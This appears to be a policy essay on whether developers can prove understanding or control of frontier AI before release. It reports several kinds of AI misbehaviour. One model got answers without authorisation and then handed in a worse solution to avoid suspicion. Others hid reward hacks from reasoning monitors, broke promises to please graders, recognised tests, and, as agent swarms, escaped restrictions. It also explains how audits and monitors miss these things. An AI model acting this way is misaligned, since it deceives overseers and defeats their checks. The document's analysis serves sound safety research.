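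It is also unclear how the results change with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reports a version of the first test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. With the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Following what a bigger model does with a single token therefore requires examining more neurons, even if each one is just as clear.

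### From labels to an explanation of behaviour

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that somebody can label, while Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of a model's operation anyone can explain. Labeling individual neurons doesn't fully explain a model because neurons work in combination. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly stood for related concepts, so the fact was still readable, though spread across them. A disposition such as being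 honest with people who can't check the answer presumably involves far more of the network than a fact does, and none of these studies traces such a disposition through a frontier model.

A model with a million neurons has two million halves, one positive and one negative for each neuron, so if 3% make no sense, 60,000 are unexplained. Most may be harmless, but a developer who has to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour can't assume that. The behaviour could equally well come from an unusual combination of neurons that all have sensible labels.

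Researchers also risk finding explanations that aren't there. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem. Several of its popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

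The November work on neurons withstands this criticism better than most. Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions inside the network. A regulator could likewise ask any developer who offers an interpretability result to run the method on a scrambled network too and show that it finds nothing there.

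All of this concerns open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that some will. The developers can find out because they have the weights.

### Searching for behaviour that somebody has hidden

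A developer doesn't need a complete explanation of a model if an audit can reliably find anything dangerous in it. Researchers measure how reliable audits are by hiding something in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI investigator then examined the models with various sets of tools.

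The auditing tools that worked best had other models write many different prompts for the model being audited. These tools examine the model's responses rather than its internals. Such an audit can be useful without giving anyone much understanding of the mechanism behind the model's behavior, and it depends on the model inadvertently revealing something in its responses.

Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made auditing harder still. So a good detection rate on one set of models may be a poor guide to the rate on another. A real frontier model would be a harder case, because any hidden aim would have arisen in ordinary training and the auditor would have no known answer to check the findings against. If the audit found nothing, the developer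 couldn't tell whether the model had no hidden aim or the audit had missed it.

Methods that start from the weights could help here, because they don't depend on finding the right prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the version before retraining. The comparison helped an auditor find backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and other faults planted in the retrained models. A developer could make this comparison for its own post-training, because it keeps earlier snapshots of its model. Outside auditors usually couldn't, and there would be no change to find if the behaviour was there from the start.

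Their other results were mixed. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

The finding most relevant to release concerns "unlearning", in which developers try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models score badly on tests of that knowledge, as a model without it would. If such a model has open weights, the case that it is safe to release would rest on a safeguard that a skilled user might undo, rather than on the model's inability to do harm.

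### Written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and for many purposes this is the best view anyone has of what they are doing. A person or another model can read it without special tools. Reading it has caught real misconduct that someone who saw only the model's solution would have missed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model, which got unauthorised access to the answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

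Reading a model's reasoning works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing, and training can change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, as when a coding model deletes a failing test.

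In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google re-examined a small training run that had not fed into any product. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

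A company that counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that read the reasoning would have missed 11 of the 100 at the start and 46 of the 126 at the end.

This was one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so its written reasoning was worth reading even after training had damaged it, though it couldn't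 support a claim that the model wasn't cheating.

Models may also differ in how much they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet, and a release decision can only take account of tests that people have already thought of.

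### Models that aim at the grade

A model whose reasoning shows no problems and that passes its alignment tests may behave well because it has adopted its developers' aims, or because it has learned to do what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

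Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Then they put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

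| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late snapshot was honest depended largely on what it predicted would score well. The same tendency appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over trivial matters such as whether to use double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers, the model's preferences barely changed.

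Training a model to cheat made it shift much further towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to hack its rewards.

These results don't show that any released model is like this. The snapshots lacked the safety training that a product gets, and o3 is an old model. The promise-breaking figures for the earlier snapshot are also a little odd, because both sets of documents made it more honest than before, probably by mentioning honesty so much. The comparison between the copies is still sound. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because pleasing the grader works in almost every training environment and companies are doing more of this training.

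Safety training may not remove reward-seeking either. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the safety graders want gets full marks, so the training has nothing to correct. This is close to what Hubinger feared in 2023, but the model needs only a habit of working out who is grading and what they reward, not a long-term plan.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This is good news for customers whatever the reason, but it is harder to use as evidence of how the models would behave unsupervised, because a model that had become better at noticing checks would also cheat less in tests. Developers could help show which explanation is right by running the two-copy experiment on the finished model and publishing the gap.

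### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, makes all the behavioural evidence harder to interpret. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common, and Mythos 5 is a later example. When Højmark and colleagues set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This is one reason the researchers planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

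Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. For example, a model that mistakes an artificial setup for a hacking puzzle may break rules that it would respect in real work. A developer doesn't know whether the results overstate or understate the model's safety, so it can't correct them by adding a safety margin. When a model recognises nearly every test, the 3/n limit on its failure rate stops being informative, however many tests it passes.

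More realistic tests make it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's simulated deployments largely avoid this problem, but they cover only ordinary conversations. An attempt to seize a company's servers is hard to stage convincingly, and the more serious the situation, the more likely a capable model is to treat it as a possible test.

The biological and chemical weapons assessment in Google's report on Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The report also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Barnett and Thiergart asked developers for this kind of openness. It lets outsiders see an argument's weak points, although stating an assumption is much easier than justifying it.

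### Control outside the laboratory

Tests of control have given some reassuring results. Dragan and Popa report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring when Google's testers tempted it to, though on rare occasions during training it had tried to game its grading. But in July 2026, OpenAI's restrictions on its agents failed during a safety test, and the agents broke into Hugging Face.

According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review reported that swarms of agents from the big AI companies escaped their restrictions over the summer and caused trouble online, in many cases without their developers realising. That last detail matters most for a control requirement, because a company can't stop agents in time if it doesn't know they have escaped.

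Swarms are also a problem for current testing, because developers mostly test a model on its own. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting something forbidden during a job, a test of one agent will look excellent, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents starts something is about 63%. Real agents aren't independent. They read each other's messages and build on each other's files, so one agent's shortcut can become the next one's starting point, and a test of a single agent can't measure that. Developers that sell a model for use in large teams would have to test it that way.

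Control over access is stronger. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, showing that a developer can cut off every customer's access to a model it runs on its own servers.

### What developers can and can't show

A regulator applying the one-sentence rule in December 2026 would get convincing evidence on some points and very little on others.

| What the regulator asks | What a developer can show now |
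|---|---|
| What do the parts of the model do? | A good deal. Most neurons in the open models that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied have short descriptions that work |
| Why does it behave well? | Not much. Researchers can trace facts and planted faults, but not general dispositions |
| How often will it misbehave in ordinary use? | Rough forecasts for common kinds of misbehaviour |
| Is it hiding an aim? | Only that a search found nothing |
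| Did a correction remove the fault? | Often only that the fault no longer shows. Shone and Dunlap found most unlearning methods hiding knowledge |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes, if it runs on the developer's servers. No, if the weights are public |
| Would the developer notice harm in time? | Not reliably, judging by the summer of 2026 |

Noticing harm in time to stop it is largely an engineering and staffing problem. Companies could log more of what their agents do, limit how many run at once and practise stopping them. A regulator could check these measures by timing how quickly a company notices and stops a harmful agent. No obvious scientific obstacle prevents a developer from meeting a demanding standard within a year or so, if it accepts slower and more expensive agents.

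A developer could spend ten times as much on audits for hidden aims and still not know what a clean result means, because there is no agreed way to measure how often an audit would miss an aim that arose naturally. The late-2026 work on neurons makes it more likely than it seemed a year earlier that researchers will eventually be able to tell whether a model has hidden aims, but nobody has yet used it to clear a frontier model. A rule that required evidence that a model has no hidden aims would in practice ban wide release today. Accepting a clean audit instead would allow the release of models that nobody understands in Hubinger's sense.

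## The argument for setting the norm early

A lawmaker who learns that a strict requirement would ban wide release today might prefer to wait until the science improves. People who want to act now think that waiting would make the rule much harder to introduce. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.
2. Once society depends on a system, withdrawing it becomes costly.
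3. Norms that people set early tend to last, and they steer what developers invest in.
4. Developers and the public can keep the norm at a bearable cost.

Therefore, people should set the norm before their dependence on AI is complete.

The norm here is the one-sentence rule, which could start as a shared expectation among companies and become law later.

### Premise 1: AI systems are becoming harder to oversee

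METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, which is about tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If that growth continued, a bill that took two years to pass would apply to models with horizons about 100 times those of models at the time of drafting. Longer tasks are harder to oversee because the reviewer gets more finished work at once and has made fewer of the decisions in it.

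The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The figures are weakest for long tasks. As of early 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

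Models do far worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. One projection was that models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. METR also had models design new evaluations, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

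This evidence counts against forecasts of imminent superintelligence more than against the premise. An agent that often fails at long tasks can be harder to oversee than one that rarely fails, because someone has to find the failures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers missed most of the silent failures.

Anthropic publishes figures that bear more directly on oversight. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90%, though it did none of the work fully autonomously. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at once. An automated screen checked more than a billion of their decisions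 that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and that about 50 of those reach a human.

People therefore read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. The 26% is less reliable because Claude did the rating. One copy studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and another judged how automated it was. The monitoring figures also count only what the monitors caught.

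AI progress seems to have sped up. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found in public data was mostly in programming and mathematics.

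Oversight could still become easier if monitoring tools improved faster than agents multiplied. Programmers stopped reading machine code long ago because the tools that produce it are reliable. But by a conservative count, only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research in a sample week in July went to safety. The amount of work per human reviewer seems to be rising, as the argument assumes, but nobody has published figures over time that would show whether the share of dangerous actions that slip through is rising too.

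### Premise 2: dependence makes withdrawal costly

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

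*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how dependence on AI might grow. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or an AI system seeking power. All three now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human labour. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money through useful work too. If AI does the work, wages no longer link what the economy produces to what people want.

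Competition pushes companies to reduce human oversight of AI, because a firm that insists on close oversight loses business to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone be careful. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and employers stop paying for the training. Human expertise can therefore disappear before AI has fully replaced it, which makes switching the AI off much harder. Companies that grow rich from AI can then lobby against limits on it, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

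Kulveit and colleagues explain a mechanism but don't measure it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, when social disruption might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues' account also poses a problem for supporters of a pre-release requirement, because they think it isn't enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions. Even if every model passed its release test, people could still gradually lose control of the economy.

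So far, people depend on AI in general more than on any single model. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks in June 2026, its customers could use older Claude models or a competitor's. Switching would have helped little if the competitors' models had all had the same fault.

A release rule also doesn't require anyone to withdraw a model that is already in use. A government could introduce the rule in 2030 and apply it only to new models. Dependence would make this harder each year, because businesses would be waiting for the next model and would have money to lobby with, but on this premise alone it would never be too late. Dependence would do more damage to the part of the norm that concerns control, since the power to withdraw a model is of little use if nobody dares to exercise it.

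### Premise 3: early norms last and steer investment

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the internet to illustrate path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers had been warning about computer security since the 1970s, and one article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet was a commercial network with many owners, it was too late to fix its basic design.

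The internet shows that early technical designs last, but it is weaker evidence that early norms do. A protocol persists because every computer has to keep communicating with the others, and no comparable need keeps a release rule in place. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, an early rule, lasted less than 15 months before his successor rescinded it.

Tobacco is a closer but less comfortable comparison. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies lobbied for a mild one-line warning on each packet, which the United States required from 1966, and how weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. An early rule can last because the companies it covers like it. Supporters of an early AI norm therefore have to worry about getting a weak norm that nobody can strengthen.

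Research on how norms spread suggests that reaching enough of the right adopters matters more than being early. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have adopted the norm, including those whose refusal would defeat its purpose, many others follow quickly, often to be accepted as respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted. Many norms never get past the first stage. An AI norm has the advantage that campaigners need to persuade only a few frontier developers, but any one of them could wreck it by refusing.

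#### Asilomar as a model

The Asilomar conference is the usual example of scientists setting a norm early. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

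The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976, before any accident had happened. It loosened them within a few years as the feared harms failed to appear, and still maintains a version today. The norm also steered research, since biologists had to develop the weakened bacteria before they could do some of the experiments.

Most of the conditions that made Asilomar work are missing from AI. The biologists largely depended on public grants, which the government could withhold, and in 1975 they had almost no products or customers to lose. They also had a technical precaution within reach, whereas AI developers have no equivalent way to rule out hidden aims. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and few members of the public took part. Asilomar shows that experts can agree on restraint before a disaster, but it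 is poor evidence that companies with billions of dollars at stake would do so without a law.

#### Whether recruits can move an industry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" that can spread norms among companies without a law. One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces push the others to copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

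This mechanism is plausible, and skilled researchers are scarce enough to have influence. But the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and he has a stake in the conclusion. Recruits may also be better at spreading practices that are easy to adopt than practices that would delay a product by months. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

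#### The risk of fixing the wrong test

If early norms last, a bad one could last too, and Hubinger feared this would happen with tests of behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic didn't want detailed safety laws in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might become dangerous but didn't know in what form, so a law could have imposed useless paperwork while missing the main risks. It supported transparency laws instead, to gather evidence for better rules later.

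Inability tests support this worry, since models outgrew several of them within a year or two. A lawmaker can address it with a law that requires developers to prove a model safe before release but lets a regulator decide what counts as proof and revise that as methods improve. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers keep the power to replace a threshold as well as adjust its value.

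This reply largely succeeds, but the more flexible the norm is, the less it influences developers, because a developer that doesn't know what next year's test will be has less reason to invest in passing it. A regulator could limit this problem by announcing its questions, such as how often an audit misses a planted aim, several years before it requires answers. Amodei no longer thinks it is too early. In the same June 2026 essay, he called for a body like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release.

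#### Whether lasting rules need a disaster

After a disaster, politicians tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready. A norm that companies already follow, with tests that people have tried out, would give them a better option than a rule written in a panic. Emergency measures are also hard to undo once a government has built an agency around them. Sceptics can argue that campaigning for an early norm may be a waste of effort, because governments usually pass strict safety laws only after people have died. But an accident isn't enough to bring about reform. The Morris worm led to a prosecution but not to a more secure internet.

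Waiting for a disaster before setting the norm is acceptable only if people can recover from the first one. The break-in at Hugging Face was a nearly ideal warning because it was alarming and did little damage, but nobody can ensure that the next failure will be as mild.

### Premise 4: people can keep the norm at a bearable cost

The direct cost of testing is rising fast but is small for the companies concerned. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost a million dollars in about six weeks. A university or a small company would find the tests much harder to afford, so a rule should probably apply only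 to the most capable models.

Delay could do much more harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is anywhere near right, more people will die for each month of delay.

The delay a rule causes depends on what it blocks. Suppose a regulator takes 90 days to check each model while the developer keeps working on the next one. Every model, including the tenth, then reaches the public 90 days late. If the developer may not use a model to build its successor until the check is over, the delays can add up to as much as 900 days after ten models. A rule that covers only wide release therefore causes fairly little delay, as long as models pass. It could also allow urgent uses early, such as a hospital using a model under supervision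 before the public can.

This assumes a test that a careful developer can pass. A requirement to rule out hidden aims would delay release indefinitely, and nobody could call that burden acceptable without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is. The fourth premise is true for a demanding standard of control, but it is currently false for a strict standard of understanding.

#### Learning without wide release

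Developers find many faults only after release, because millions of users try things that no tester would. A rule that delayed release could therefore leave developers knowing less about their models. OpenAI's simulated deployments, for example, need recent conversations with real users.

But a developer can learn a good deal from a limited release and from its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents make more than a billion decisions a month. Amodei also says that today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, while slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection therefore supports releasing a model in stages, with a check before each stage, rather than having no requirement. It is still partly right about very rare failures, which may appear only when a model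 is handling 100 million tasks a day.

#### Rivals that might not comply

A company that follows the norm could lose to one that doesn't. Anthropic makes this argument about pauses in development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would only change who leads, and it wants a verifiable mechanism that covers several companies in several countries. Amodei adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

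The objection about foreign competition is weaker against a release rule than against a pause. A release law applies to everyone who sells in the market, including Chinese companies, so domestic firms don't lose customers at home to less careful foreign ones. Developers can continue training models during the check and keep most of their technical lead, though they lose some of the income that funds this work. China also has its own reasons to control what companies release, and already requires security assessments for many public AI services, largely to police political content.

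No national law can stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights. If the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, a release rule in one country delays a dangerous ability by less than a year. That delay could still be useful, for example by giving companies time to fix the security flaws that a new model can find. A longer delay needs an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't commit either country to hold a model back.

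### How much to slow down, and who decides

Amodei once thought it made little sense to slow AI down, and in September 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even a year or two and researchers spent it on alignment. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

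In November he outlined five principles for legislation, one of which would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will do some of this before any law requires it, but only for 14 days.

Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is hopelessly inadequate. After the September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

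The six generations are a guess, but the total of 84 days weakens the argument because it also falls far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is much closer. Amodei's aim therefore depends almost entirely on getting other companies to accept the longer wait, and he presents the 14 days as only a small first step.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Anthropic replies that its competitors would carry on without it. Whether they would is partly a factual question, and there is some tension in Amodei's position on it. If a leading company's example influences its rivals as strongly as he says, a longer wait at Anthropic should influence them too. If rivals follow only when a practice requires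 little sacrifice, the race to the top can't produce the slowdown he wants, and only governments can.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches the same conclusion about governments for a different reason. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and because they fear large fines. Without a similar law and similar fines, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit the energy company Enron before its collapse. He adds that if evaluators earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn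 for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who has asked for binding laws as well as voluntary commitments. But METR's experience supports his main point. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, but it had no power to publish that evidence. If companies set the norm early, it may last only until keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public would need it most.

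## Rules in other fields that demand understanding or control first

Other industries have followed expensive safety rules for decades, mostly because the law requires it. Russell's Senate testimony started from some of these rules, and supporters of a pre-release requirement often cite them. The rules differ widely in what they require, and several matter less in 2026 than they did a few years ago.

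| Field | What someone must show | To whom | Before what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | That the drug is safe, and effective in controlled studies | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Sale |
| Airliners (US) | That the design meets federal safety standards | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Carrying passengers |
| Nuclear plants | That the reactor stays safe in normal running and in foreseeable accidents | The national regulator | Construction, and again before operation |
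| Consumer credit (US) | The main reasons for refusing a loan | The applicant | Nothing; the reasons follow the refusal |
| Bank models (US) | That the model is well designed and works as expected | Independent experts, usually at the bank | Normally first use |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | That people can exercise judgement over the use of force | Senior defence officials | Development, and again before fielding |
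| AI prescribing (Utah) | That each early prescription is right | A physician | The patient gets the medicine |
| Research papers (STOC 2027) | That an author can explain the paper | The conference committee | Acceptance |

### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test it. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required them to show, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, that the drug works. Both requirements are still in force.

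Neither duty includes explaining how the drug works. In its labelling rules, the FDA asks companies to summarise what they know about the mechanism and to say so if they don't know it. The label for lithium, which the FDA approved for mania in 1970, still lists its mechanism as unknown. Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century anyway, which suggests that society sometimes accepts a powerful product nobody can explain.

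Drug trials are a good comparison for AI testing when the harms are ordinary, because a trial measures what happens to people much like the future patients. But some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs cannot do. Drug trials are also too small to detect rare harms. The last trials before approval usually include between 300 and 3,000 people. If none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, according to the 3/n formula.

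The FDA can accept this because doctors keep reporting side effects after approval and a company can stop selling the drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. The case is evidence against relying on withdrawal, and developers can't withdraw an AI model once they have released its weights publicly.

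The best argument for copying drug law is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data and refused to approve the drug without it. The law let her do this without knowing that thalidomide harmed unborn children. More than 10,000 children elsewhere were born with severe malformations. About 20,000 Americans still took the drug, because the company could give it to doctors for loosely supervised trials. Congress tightened the rules on trials in 1962. An AI law that covered only wide release would leave a similar gap if it let a company call almost any deployment a trial.

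### Aircraft

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new kind of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA confirming that the design meets federal standards. Under those standards, a system failure that would bring the aircraft down has to be "extremely improbable", which under FAA guidance means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

Nobody could establish such a rate by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night. For hardware, engineers instead calculate the rate from how often individual parts fail, and show that no single failure can cause a crash. Software doesn't wear out like hardware, so the FAA accepts a standard called DO-178C. For the most critical software, developers have to trace every piece of code to a requirement, remove any code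 that nobody can account for, and test every decision the code can make.

This is probably the closest thing in ordinary engineering to a demand for understanding. A frontier model would fail it completely, because nobody wrote the model's weights and so nobody can trace them to requirements.

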